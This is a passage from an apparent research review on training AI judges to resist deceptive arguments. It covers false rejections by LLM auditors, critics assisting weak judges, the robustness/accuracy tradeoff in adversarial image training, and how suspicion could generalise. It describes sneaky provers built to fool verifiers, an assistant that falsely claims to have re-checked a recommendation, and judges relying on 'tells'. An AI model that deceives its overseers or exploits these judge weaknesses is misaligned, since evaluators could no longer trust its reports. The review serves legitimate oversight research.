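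With the explanations held constant, the conservative instruction raised false rejections from 11.3% to 14.3% and barely changed d'. It moved the threshold about a third of the way back to its level without an explanation. The effect was especially clear in Gemma 3-12B, which went from rejecting 25.8% of wrong answers to 48.5%, and from rejecting 9.8% of correct answers to 24.8%, while its d' stayed at 0.64. At the other extreme, InternVL3.5-8B rejected slightly fewer wrong answers with the instruction than without it.

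A hardened judge therefore has to outperform both the original judge and a judge given this one sentence to justify its training.

### Auditors that reject correct work

Chen and colleagues found unhardened judges that erred the other way. They had five language models audit restaurant recommendations. In one of the 19 tasks, a user wanted an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and good service. The judge saw the candidate restaurants, a few customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which either met every requirement or violated exactly one. When the recommendation was wrong, one of the reviews always revealed the problem.

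The experimenters then varied how the assistant described its own work, while keeping the restaurant and the reviews the same. At the first level, the assistant gave only the recommendation. At the second, it added a four-step summary. At the third, it went through the requirements one by one and said that it had checked each. At the fourth, it also said that it had re-examined one particular requirement, a claim that was false whenever the recommendation was wrong.

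Across 4,551 judgments, the judges caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level, but they often rejected good ones too. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, false rejections rose from 39% with no account to 50% with the summary and 60% with the detailed account. The fourth level had no further effect, which counts against the idea that length alone caused the increase.

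Over the same range, c fell from −0.94 to −1.59, while d' rose from 2.42 to 2.66. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a pure threshold shift. The data are consistent with that interpretation but can't establish it, because the judges missed too few errors for a reliable estimate of d'. The five judges missed about four of 285 wrong recommendations with no account and none with the detailed account. If they had missed the same four again, d' would have been about 1.9, and the judges would have seemed to be getting worse. The experiment does establish that the judges rejected many more correct answers when there were almost no additional errors to catch.

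False-rejection rates changed little for the two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and neither model showed a reliable trend. The other three models were much more susceptible, as the table shows.

| | No account, reviews unlabeled | Fullest account, reviews unlabeled | No account, reviews labeled | Fullest account, reviews labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
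| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The labels named the restaurant each review was about. Without them, about 60% of the reasons judges gave for rejecting correct recommendations were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. That reason disappeared when the reviews were labeled. It is debatable whether those rejections were over-skeptical. The instructions told the judges to verify claims against the evidence, and a judge who can't connect the evidence to the claim has some grounds for refusing to approve it. The rejection rates with unlabeled reviews therefore probably overstate how unreasonable the judges were.

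False rejections are harder to excuse when the reviews are labeled, but they still rose by 25 to 40 points in the three susceptible models as the assistant described its checks more fully. In about half of these cases, the judge objected that no review confirmed one of the requirements, treating "not proven" as "wrong". In most of the others, it cited a review that seemed to count against the restaurant. The finding comes from 19 tasks about restaurants and may not carry over to other kinds of answer, but it shows that a judge can become suspicious of honest work without any training on deceptive arguments.

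Looking at a judge's confidence would help a developer catch false rejections by Gemma and Claude Opus 4.6, but it would help little with Qwen, which made the most. Gemma's average confidence was 75.6 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91.3 when it rightly accepted one. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar gap. Qwen's averages were almost equal, at 94.4 and 94.9.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that if half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, moving from no account to a detailed one raises the total number of errors from 202 to 300. The judges' suspicion prevents about seven misses but adds 105 false rejections, so the detailed account is worthwhile only if a miss is at least fifteen times as bad as a false rejection. At the same error rates, if 5% of recommendations were wrong, a miss would have to be about 285 times as bad. Both ratios are rough because they depend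 on the four missed recommendations.

### Why one model can err both ways

Both experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, and accompanying text changed its false rejections in opposite directions. When it judged answers about images, a plain explanation reduced false rejections from 33.3% to 17.9%. When it audited restaurant recommendations with labeled reviews, an account of the assistant's checks increased false rejections from 5% to 30%.

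One likely reason is that the explanations of images gave evidence for the answer, such as which line on a chart finished second from the bottom, while the restaurant assistant mostly just asserted that it had checked and that all was well. The multimodal experiment included a text of this second kind as a control, a paragraph of generic remarks about careful examination with no details about the particular image. The control text raised Gemma's false rejections from 33.3% to 40.5% and, on average across the 14 judges, moved c slightly towards rejection, by 0.08.

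An explanation that didn't fit the question had a far greater effect. When the experimenters attached reasoning from a different question, c moved towards rejection by 0.95, and the judges rejected 54.0% of the correct answers. The judges had been asked only whether the answer was right, but the bad reasoning led them to reject answers they would otherwise have accepted. This matters for hardening because people often give poor reasons for correct answers, and unhardened judges are already more likely to reject those answers.

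Judges also reject more correct answers when evidence is missing. When 11 of the multimodal judges received a blank image and no explanation, they rejected 54.3% of the correct answers, compared with 25.9% when they could see the real image. Adding a plain explanation to the blank image lowered the figure to 29.6%, so a plausible text largely made up for the missing image. The restaurant auditors were in a somewhat similar position when the reviews had no labels, but the text they received contained nothing that could make up for the missing labels.

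The instructions may also have contributed to the difference. Chen and colleagues told their judges that they were independent quality-control reviewers and that the assistant was sometimes wrong. The multimodal judges only had to say whether an answer was correct. Nobody has run the two experiments with the instructions swapped, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the role, the text or the subject.

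Within a single task, a judge can be too strict about some answers and too lenient about others. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge with no answer key that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter. Its hit rate also fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. An average over easy and hard problems would make such a judge look moderate. If hardening then made it stricter on all problems, correct answers to the hard ones would be most at risk of being rejected.

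### When a critic joins the judge

Another way to counter a judge that agrees too readily is to add a critic. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model write a solution to a problem and a critic examine it and decide whether to agree. A weaker model then gave the verdict. For comparison, the same judge also heard the writer defend its solution without a critic present. In that setup, judges tended to agree with the writer whether or not it was right.

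The critic helped in three of the five model pairings. Elasky and colleagues measured the improvement with macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and wrong answers. A reader objected that this score favours balanced verdicts, so a judge that only rejected more often might seem to have improved. In reply, the researchers reported changes in accuracy and balanced accuracy in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a rewritten account that also adds mathematics problems.

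Those two changes are enough to calculate how the rejection rates for correct and wrong answers changed. In one pairing on programming problems, 73.7% of the solutions were correct. Adding the critic raised accuracy by 7.6 points and balanced accuracy by 14.3. Only accuracy depends on the base rate, so just one pair of changes in the rejection rates fits both figures. The judge must have rejected about 28 points more of the wrong solutions and almost exactly the same share of the correct ones as before. The published fall of 7.3 to 10.0 points in false acceptances appears to be a share of all solutions rather than of the wrong ones, which makes the gain look smaller than it was. The same calculation for the other two pairings, using the writers' solo success rates, gives rises in the hit rate of about 27 and 24 points.

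Adding the critic worked better than the conservative instruction, probably because the critic brought new information. On programming problems, it could point to an input that made the code fail. The instruction told judges to be more careful but gave them no new information. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them.

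Even in the successful pairings, the judges may have relied too much on the critic. In the programming pairing described above, the judge's recall (the share of cases it correctly picks out) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that gap arises because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly approved whatever the critic concluded, although they were prompted to verify the solution themselves.

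That deference did little harm here because the critic could agree with a correct solution, and the researchers accept that their debate was not adversarial. A critic rewarded for winning would have an incentive to attack correct solutions too. If the judge deferred to it, false rejections would rise and the judge might look over-skeptical. But the exchange doesn't change the judge's weights, so these rejections would stop once the critic was removed, whereas suspicion learned in training would remain.

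## What does adversarial training of image classifiers predict?

Researchers have spent about a decade training image classifiers to resist adversarial inputs, and this training usually makes the classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. All the adversarially trained models in this section learned to resist small changes to pixels rather than deceptive arguments, so they provide evidence about judges only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because researchers have measured this loss of accuracy in nearly two hundred models and developed competing explanations for it.

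### Training against the worst case

An attacker can often make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog by changing each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. The largest change allowed is written ε (epsilon). For small color photographs it is usually 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

Adversarial training prepares the classifier for these attacks. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write its goal as a min-max problem:

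minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum, over changes δ no larger than ε, of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y its true label, θ the classifier's weights, and L the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is. The attacker solves the inner problem by searching for the change to the image that most increases the loss. The trainer then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image, and the two steps repeat throughout training. The hardening loop for judges has the same structure, with a sneaky writer in place of the program that alters pixels.

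Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack. Adversarial training can lower standard accuracy, even though it adds difficult examples to the training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised standard accuracy when they had few training images, especially of handwritten digits. But as they added more images, the adversarially trained classifiers had lower standard accuracy than the ordinary ones.

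### One strong feature and many weak ones

To explain the loss, they invented a simple classification problem. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, which the classifier has to guess from two kinds of feature. The strong feature is a single number that equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and otherwise has the opposite sign. The weak features are numbers scattered around a small value, η, when the label is +1 and around −η when it is −1, with a standard deviation of 1.

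Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each feature points to the right label only about 51% of the time, but their average does so about 99.9% of the time because the noise mostly cancels out. An ordinary classifier therefore does best by relying on the weak features.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is twice η. This is far too little to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it is enough to move the weak features from around 0.03 to around −0.03, where they look exactly as they would if the label were reversed. The classifier that relied on their average is now right about 0.1% of the time.

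The theorem shows that no classifier can escape this problem. If the attacker can change each feature by at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − standard accuracy).

When p is 95%, the fraction in brackets is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. At 96% standard accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%.

The proof considers inputs where the strong feature and the weak features disagree. In unaltered data this happens about 5% of the time, and the strong feature is nearly always the wrong one. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts, because a fifth of 5% is 1%, its whole error rate. Under attack, the weak features always point to the wrong label. The strong feature is right 95% of the time, so 95% of inputs now contain a conflict, and the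 classifier gets them right only if it follows the strong feature. These conflicts look the same to the classifier as natural ones, so it gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of all inputs.

More data wouldn't help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that adversarial training of a simple linear classifier on this problem gives the weak features no weight. The resulting classifier uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. With the numbers above, it makes fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary classifier only if attackers alter more than about 5% of inputs.

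### How much accuracy real classifiers lost

The same paper reports losses on real images. The table gives its results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. An ordinary classifier got 92.2% of the unaltered images right and at most 1% of the attacked ones.

| Largest change per pixel | Standard accuracy, all training images attacked | Standard accuracy, half attacked | Robust accuracy, all attacked | Robust accuracy, half attacked |
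|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 90.1% | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 88.3% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 84.7% | 41.9% | 37.6% |

The loss grew with the strength of the attack, reaching 12.6 points at 8/255. Leaving half of the training images unaltered recovered 5.1 of those points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.3 points. On handwritten digits, standard accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 97.4% with the strongest attack, and leaving half the images unaltered recovered most of that with almost no loss of robustness.

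Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, found that hardening lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, from 75.8% to 71.5%, on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. In visualisations, the hardened classifier responded to the outlines of objects but not to fine textures, such as a dog's hair or an insect's wing. When they replaced the textures in the test images and kept the outlines, the hardened classifier scored 11.1% and the ordinary one 6.9%. These results fit the idea that hardening discards weak features, including texture, but a few visualisations and altered images can't establish that texture accounts for the lost accuracy.

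### Is the loss inevitable?

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors a classifier makes under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of unaltered inputs that it gets right but that are close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

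Their example of the worst possible conflict between the two parts is a line divided into stripes of width ε, labeled positive and negative in turn. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can move any point into a neighboring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. If a classifier instead calls every point positive, an attack can't change its answer. It is wrong half the time with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

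The TRADES training method lets a developer choose how much weight to give to keeping the classifier's output stable under attack. On CIFAR-10, increasing this weight gave smaller gains in robustness for each point of standard accuracy lost. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowered standard accuracy by 4.3 points and increased robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by another 5.3 points and increased robust accuracy by only 6.0.

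In both invented problems, the attacker can make an input with one label look like an input with the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this is true of real images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack can change a pixel by only 0.031, about a seventh as much. In a set of photographs of house numbers, the smallest difference between classes was about three times the size of the attack, after the researchers removed three faulty examples.

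When the gap between classes is more than 2ε, where ε is the farthest an attack can move an image, a perfect classifier exists. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An attacked image stays within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other class, so its label doesn't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in the task.

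They attribute much of the loss in accuracy to poor generalisation. Their hardened CIFAR-10 classifier classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones, while an ordinary classifier scored 100% and 93.8%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one part, narrowed the gap. On the house numbers, it raised one hardened classifier's standard accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2%, close to the 96.7% of an ordinary classifier trained the same way. On CIFAR-10, it added less than two percentage points to any hardened classifier's standard accuracy.

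The perfect classifier may be impossible to find, however, because it depends on knowing every image that could belong to each class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns against assuming that a classifier can be learned just because it exists. In the problems covered by its "No Free Robustness" theorem, a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but that doesn't mean a training method can find one that is both robust and accurate.

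### How true examples can make a classifier worse

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how accuracy can fall even when a predictor that is both robust and accurate exists and the model can represent it. They doubt that the conflict described by Tsipras and colleagues applies to imperceptible changes, because people recognise the altered images perfectly well. They attribute the loss to finite training data.

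For example, suppose each input is a list of three numbers and the true answer is the first number plus the third, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 1). The learner sees one example, (0, 0, 1), whose answer is 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Its first weight is wrong, but the other two are correct.

The learner then gets a second example, (1, 1, 0), whose answer is also 1. The label has no noise. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1), which split the weight equally between the first two numbers because neither example shows which one matters. This halves the learner's error on the first number but adds an error on the second. If the second number varies much more than the first in ordinary inputs, the new error does more harm than the old one did. With ten times the variance of the first, the average squared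 error rises from 1 to 2.75.

Adversarial training adds many altered images to the training data, all correctly labeled. Fitting them can still make the classifier less accurate on other images, where few training examples constrain its predictions. If this causes the loss of accuracy, the loss should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10.

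That seems to contradict the earlier finding that hardening helps with few training images and hurts with many. Both could be true if the loss in accuracy first grows with more data and then shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues that predicts this pattern for weak attacks. It also predicts a tradeoff that remains regardless of the amount of data when attacks are strong enough to change the true label.

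The finite-data explanation also suggests a remedy, called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images.
2. Use it to label a large pool of unlabeled images.
3. Train the hardened classifier on both sets, with and without attacks.

Training the hardened classifier on the ordinary classifier's labels keeps their predictions close on ordinary images. In noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabeled data, this provably removes the loss of accuracy. The hardened predictor's error on ordinary inputs is no higher than the ordinary predictor's, and attacks don't increase it.

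In practice, the method roughly halved the loss. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with attacks of up to 8/255. Self-training used 500,000 unlabeled images.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

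Self-training reduced the standard accuracy lost to adversarial training from 7.9 points to 3.4. The remaining gap is slightly larger if the ordinary classifier also uses the unlabeled images, because its accuracy then reaches 96.4%. When the training used weaker attacks, the self-trained classifier had higher standard accuracy than the ordinary one. Training against attacks that rotated or shifted the image had not reduced standard accuracy, and self-training raised it from 95.0% to 95.8%.

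The labels from the ordinary classifier seem essential. Another method used the same unlabeled images to make the classifier stable under attack but did not train it to match those labels, and its standard accuracy was just 83.2%.

### Where the tradeoff stands in 2026

Hardened classifiers have improved greatly but still have lower standard accuracy than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary models. Where Bunzel could match a hardened model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss of standard accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four tests. On CIFAR-10 with attacks of up to 8/255, the average loss was 7.6 points. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because Bunzel had no figure for the exact one, but the losses were still 4.0 to 14.0 points among exact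 matches alone. Only two hardened models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.3% of attacked ones. The hardened classifier from 2018 scored 79.6% and 41.9%, though with a different network and a different test of robustness. The best ordinary model correctly classifies 99.5% of ordinary images, so the most robust model still makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on them.

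Bunzel covers models only up to 2024, so newer ones may do better. But *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the tradeoff as hard to handle, and credits extra unlabeled data with easing it.

Theorists have become more optimistic. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies classifiers that can draw a decision boundary of any shape. It proves that training against attacks of size ε moves the boundary from its best position by at most order ε if the best boundary is smooth, and at most order √ε if it has corners. This is compatible with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues because that theorem requires an attack large enough to reverse the weak features, while the newer guarantee becomes tight only as attacks become very small.

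The guarantee also requires an enormous amount of data. The number of examples must grow roughly as 1 ÷ ε^(C×d), where d is the number of values in each input and C is between 1.5 and 3. If ε is 0.1 and each input has only ten values, the guarantee requires at least 10^15 examples, and even a small photograph has thousands of values. The proof therefore supports the claim that robustness and accuracy are compatible in principle, but it doesn't show how to get both with a realistic dataset.

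### From pixels to arguments

For a judge, the strong feature might be the result of redoing a sum or running a program, and the weak features might be fluency, detail, confidence and tidy layout. Each weak feature is little evidence alone. Together they could be good evidence that an honest answer is correct, if people who know a subject tend to explain it better, but a dishonest writer can fake all of them at once.

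If so, a hardened judge would learn to ignore how an answer is written and rely on what it can check. Its accuracy on ordinary answers would drop to p, which now stands for how often its own checking gives the right verdict. The analogy therefore predicts that hardening lowers accuracy most for judges that are worst at checking. A judge that checks correctly 95% of the time would lose about five points, as in the invented problem, one that does so 70% of the time would lose about thirty, and one that can't check at all would have to guess.

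Those are often the judges that developers want to harden. The judge in the prover-verifier experiment had far less compute than the writer. The multimodal judges did only slightly better than guessing, so they may have few other reliable cues to use.

But the strong feature in the invented problem is safe only because the attacker can't change any number by much. The writer of a deceptive argument has no such limit and can rewrite the whole argument, or even falsely claim to have checked it, as the restaurant assistant did. A judge can therefore treat a check as a strong feature only if it does the check itself or can trust whoever did.

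The two best reasons for thinking that image classifiers can avoid the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy don't apply to arguments. Images of cats and dogs are far apart, but a correct proof and a wrong one may differ by a single minus sign. People easily recognise an altered photograph, but they fall for plausible wrong arguments, so human judgment isn't evidence that a perfectly robust judge is possible. A loss still isn't inevitable, because a judge that can reliably redo the calculation loses almost no accuracy by ignoring the prose around it.

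Whether results from image classifiers apply also depends on what the judge has to assess. If it only has to decide whether the final answer is correct, rewriting the argument doesn't change the right verdict, much as altering pixels in a photo of a cat doesn't change the correct label. If it has to assess the reasoning, a rewritten argument may deserve a different verdict, so results about changes that preserve the label no longer apply.

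The finite-data explanation transfers more easily to judges, because it requires only a limited set of examples and a learner that prefers simple fits. Training a judge on arguments written to win its approval could make its verdicts on ordinary answers less accurate, even if every training label is correct. If so, adding ordinary answers to the training data should reduce the loss of accuracy.

Neither explanation predicts that the judge will lean toward rejection. In the problem devised by Tsipras and colleagues, the two labels are symmetric. If one label means "correct" and the other "wrong", hardening raises both false rejections and false acceptances from about 0.1% to 5%. Sensitivity (d') falls from 6.0 to 3.3 while the criterion (c) stays at zero, so the judge becomes less accurate but not over-skeptical. In the striped example, too, a judge that rejected everything would be no more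 robust than one that accepted everything.

The measurements also can't show whether a judge's added errors would be false rejections or false acceptances, because image studies usually report accuracy averaged over all classes. Yang and colleagues warn that this average can hide errors concentrated in one class. Suppose a judge starts with 7.8% false rejections and 7.8% false acceptances on a test where half the answers are wrong, and its accuracy then falls from 92.2% to 79.6%, as the CIFAR-10 classifier's did. False rejections would rise to about 20% if the loss were spread evenly, but to about 33% if it fell entirely on correct answers.

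Errors are less likely to be spread evenly for judges than for image classifiers. An attack on images can target any class, but the sneaky writer in the hardening loop only makes wrong answers look right, and nobody does the reverse to correct answers.

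## How could training on deceptive arguments become general suspicion?

A judge trained on deceptive arguments could become suspicious of ordinary answers in at least four ways. It could learn to expect too many wrong answers, to distrust persuasive writing, to recognise the writer that deceived it, or to treat anything unproven as wrong. Each would make the judge wrongly reject different answers, so an experimenter can test for them separately. Most of the evidence so far comes from phishing training, fake-news detectors and toy problems, so it is only indirect evidence about judges trained this way.

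### Expecting too many wrong answers

Bayes' rule combines how common wrong answers are with the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an answer's appearance points towards "wrong":

odds that this answer is wrong = (share wrong ÷ share correct) × likelihood ratio

If both errors are equally bad, the judge makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting whenever the odds on the left are above 1, which means whenever

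likelihood ratio > share correct ÷ share wrong.

So the threshold is the odds that an answer is correct before the judge reads it, which are 1 when half the answers are wrong and 19 when 5% are. This is Lynn and Barrett's β when both kinds of error are equally bad.

Suppose a judge with a d' of 2 learns its threshold from training data in which half the answers are wrong. Developers then use it on 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong.

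| | Threshold learned in training | Threshold that minimises total errors |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 1.47 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 950 | 151 | 6 |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 50 | 42 | 16 |
| Total errors | 159 | 40 |

Accepting everything would cause only 50 errors, less than a third as many as the training threshold causes. The threshold learned from balanced training is right for this setting only if a false acceptance is 19 times as bad as a false rejection. It does less harm when the judge discriminates better. With a d' of 4, it would reject about 22 correct answers.

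Training a judge only to rank correct solutions above wrong ones doesn't teach it how common wrong ones are. But someone still has to choose the score below which the judge rejects a solution, and choosing it on a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions would bring the problem back.

People who practise spotting phishing emails show the predicted pattern. *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?* (Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez, 2024) analysed 593 people who each trained on 40 emails, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing. The share of phishing in training strongly affected how much c changed (p < 0.001) but had no detectable effect on d' (p = 0.284). People who trained on 25% phishing became slightly less ready to call an email phishing, while those who trained on 50% or 75% became more ready. *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience*,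 by Cranford, Singh and colleagues, reports that the tests before and after training each contained two phishing emails out of ten, and that more phishing in training led to larger increases in both hits and false alarms.

About half of the participants lost a point for each mistake, but this penalty made no significant difference. The theory predicts this, because the penalty was the same for both kinds of error and so didn't make either one worse relative to the other.

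These people were trained against phishing emails rather than deceptive arguments. Everyone saw 40 emails, so people who saw a larger share of phishing also saw more examples of it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Cranford and colleagues' computer model suggests that the examples could be enough to produce the suspicion. It classifies each email by how close its meaning is to emails in its memory, without calculating a base rate or setting a threshold, and it reproduced the human pattern with slight exaggeration. A judge might likewise become suspicious simply because so many of the answers it learned from were wrong.

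An experimenter can test for this mechanism by varying the share of wrong answers in a judge's training while keeping the kinds of answer the same. If the mechanism is present, c should fall as that share rises, while d' should barely change. The extra rejections should be of answers the judge was already unsure about, whatever their style.

A second test is to correct the judge's probabilities for the base rate. If a judge trained on a balanced mixture gives an answer a 90% chance of being wrong, the odds are 9 to 1. Where only 5% of answers are wrong, dividing those odds by 19 lowers the chance to about 32%, so the judge should accept the answer. The correction subtracts the same amount from every answer's log odds, as *Towards an optimal decision strategy of visual search* (2014) shows for people looking for a target in a display. If the correction removes the extra false rejections, the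 base rate probably caused them.

### Distrusting persuasive writing

Adversarially trained image classifiers learn to ignore weak but informative features. A judge could go further and count such features against an answer. Suppose 80% of the wrong answers in training are persuasively written, and 20% of the correct ones are. By Bayes' rule, persuasive writing then quadruples the odds that an answer is wrong, and plain writing cuts them to a quarter.

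This works in training, but in everyday use persuasive writing might be equally common among correct and wrong answers. If the judge keeps making the same adjustment, it will reject too many correct answers that are written persuasively and accept too many wrong answers that aren't. The table assumes that the judge can tell correct answers from wrong ones with a d' of 2 from the content alone, and that half the answers are wrong.

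| | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| A judge that ignores style | 16% | 16% |
| A judge that distrusts persuasion, on persuasive answers | 38% | 5% |
| The same judge, on plain answers | 5% | 38% |

If half the test answers are persuasive, both error rates average about 21%, so the judge looks slightly less accurate but not biased towards rejection. On a test with mostly confident, well-argued answers, the same judge would look badly over-skeptical.

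Fake-news detectors learn from deceptive text, though this text is news articles rather than arguments for an answer. *Localization of Fake News Detection via Multitask Transfer Learning* (2019) reports an example of each error the table predicts. Its classifier labeled a gossip article fake because gossip in the Philippine press shares the insinuating, clickbait style of fake news. It labeled an opinion piece real because such pieces tend to state facts plainly before giving an opinion. Neither article was necessarily real or fake, and two articles can only illustrate the mechanism.

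*Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that detectors tended to call machine-written text fake whether or not it was true. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reports that the detectors even rejected real news that a language model had paraphrased. A judge trained against deceptive arguments might likewise reject an honest person's answer because a language model tidied it up.

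It can be hard to predict which style a judge will distrust. *SoK* (2023), a review of machine learning for misinformation detection, tested a classifier whose true training articles all came from Reuters. The researchers gave it 100 articles each from Reuters and *The New York Times*, after editing half of each set. The classifier couldn't effectively tell the true articles from the untrue ones, but it was less likely to label an article true if it came from Reuters. One would expect the opposite if it had simply learned to associate Reuters' style with truth.

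People can make this mistake too. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* compared ways of training people to spot phishing. One participant rejected a genuine email from a mayor's office, reasoning that the office was "used as the 'authority' hence it is phishing". Phishing emails often appeal to authority, but genuine emails can come from authorities too. Participants in every group were overly suspicious of genuine emails, so this example doesn't show that one kind of training caused the mistake.

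A judge's rejection of persuasive answers doesn't prove that style is the cause, because those answers may also differ in subject or difficulty. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* raises this problem for real entertainment news that language models reject, and uses a style swap, which changes only the style, to test whether style can explain the rejections. An experimenter could take correct maths solutions, add the persuasive lines that Hwang and colleagues added to wrong ones, and show them to a judge before and after hardening. If the lines lower the hardened judge's acceptance rate but not the original judge's, hardening has taught it to distrust persuasion.

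### Recognising the deceiver

A judge can also do well in training by learning how a particular deceiver writes. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, call this detecting a "tell", a feature of the arguer's messages that correlates with the right verdict but has nothing to do with the proof.

Evaluators may rely on tells because recognising a writer is often easier than checking a claim. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) trained a detector to separate true from false text written by the same language model. The detector was right 71% of the time, but only 62% when the false statements were short. It did much better at telling machine text from human text.

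Learning to reject a sneaky writer's habits harms ordinary answers only if honest writers share those habits. If the sneaky writer ends every solution with the same odd phrase, the judge can reject that phrase without affecting ordinary answers, though it will miss a new deceiver who avoids the phrase. If the judge instead recognizes the sneaky writer by its habit of rounding numbers too early, it will also reject correct answers from honest people who round early.

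When a training mixture contains only a helpful writer and a sneaky one, "reject the sneaky writer" and "reject everyone except the helpful writer" fit the data equally well. A judge that learns the second rule by picking up the helpful writer's habits could do more harm, because almost every answer in everyday use comes from someone else.

To find out whether a judge relies on a tell, Anil and colleagues freeze it and give its opponent more resources. They tried this on two toy problems:

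- **Numbers.** A network called the prover sees a 0 or a 1 and sends one of 16 symbols to a judge that can't see the number. The prover always wants the judge to answer "1", but it can send the symbol "1" only when the number really is 1.
- **Images.** A small image contains a plus sign in one of two colors. The prover always argues for the same color and tells the judge where to look, because the judge can see only part of the image.

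After training, the researchers froze the judge and attacked it in two ways. They kept training the prover against it, and they used an optimiser to search directly for messages it would accept. Either attack can remove the habits that let the judge detect the old prover's deception. For comparison, they also attacked a judge trained with a fully cooperative prover.

The hardened judge had a recall of 1.0 in every test, so it accepted all the true claims. Its precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, was 1.0 in three of the four tests and 0.99 against directly optimised messages in the image problem. The judge trained with a cooperative prover also had a recall of 1.0, but its reported precision was 0.0. That figure can't be precision, because half of the claims were true and the judge accepted all of them, so its precision was at least 0.5. The paper also calls the figure "specificity",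 the share of false claims rejected. A specificity of 0.0 makes sense, and means that this judge accepted every false claim.

These results show that a judge can resist deception without relying on a telltale sign and without rejecting correct claims. But the researchers stopped training on the number problem only when the judge had learned a sound method or scored perfectly, and they reported the best of four runs on the image problem. The messages were also optimised to convince the judge, so the perfect recall is only weak evidence that the judge would accept true claims explained in an ordinary way.

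To test whether a tell harms ordinary answers, an experimenter needs honest and dishonest writers who took no part in training. If the judge has learned the sneaky writer's habits, it should wrongly accept more answers from new deceivers, but it should not wrongly reject more answers from honest newcomers unless they share those habits. If it has learned the helpful writer's habits, it should wrongly reject more answers from honest newcomers. As a further check, the experimenter could have the helpful writer's correct solutions paraphrased, which removes the habits and keeps the mathematics.

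### Treating "not shown" as "wrong"

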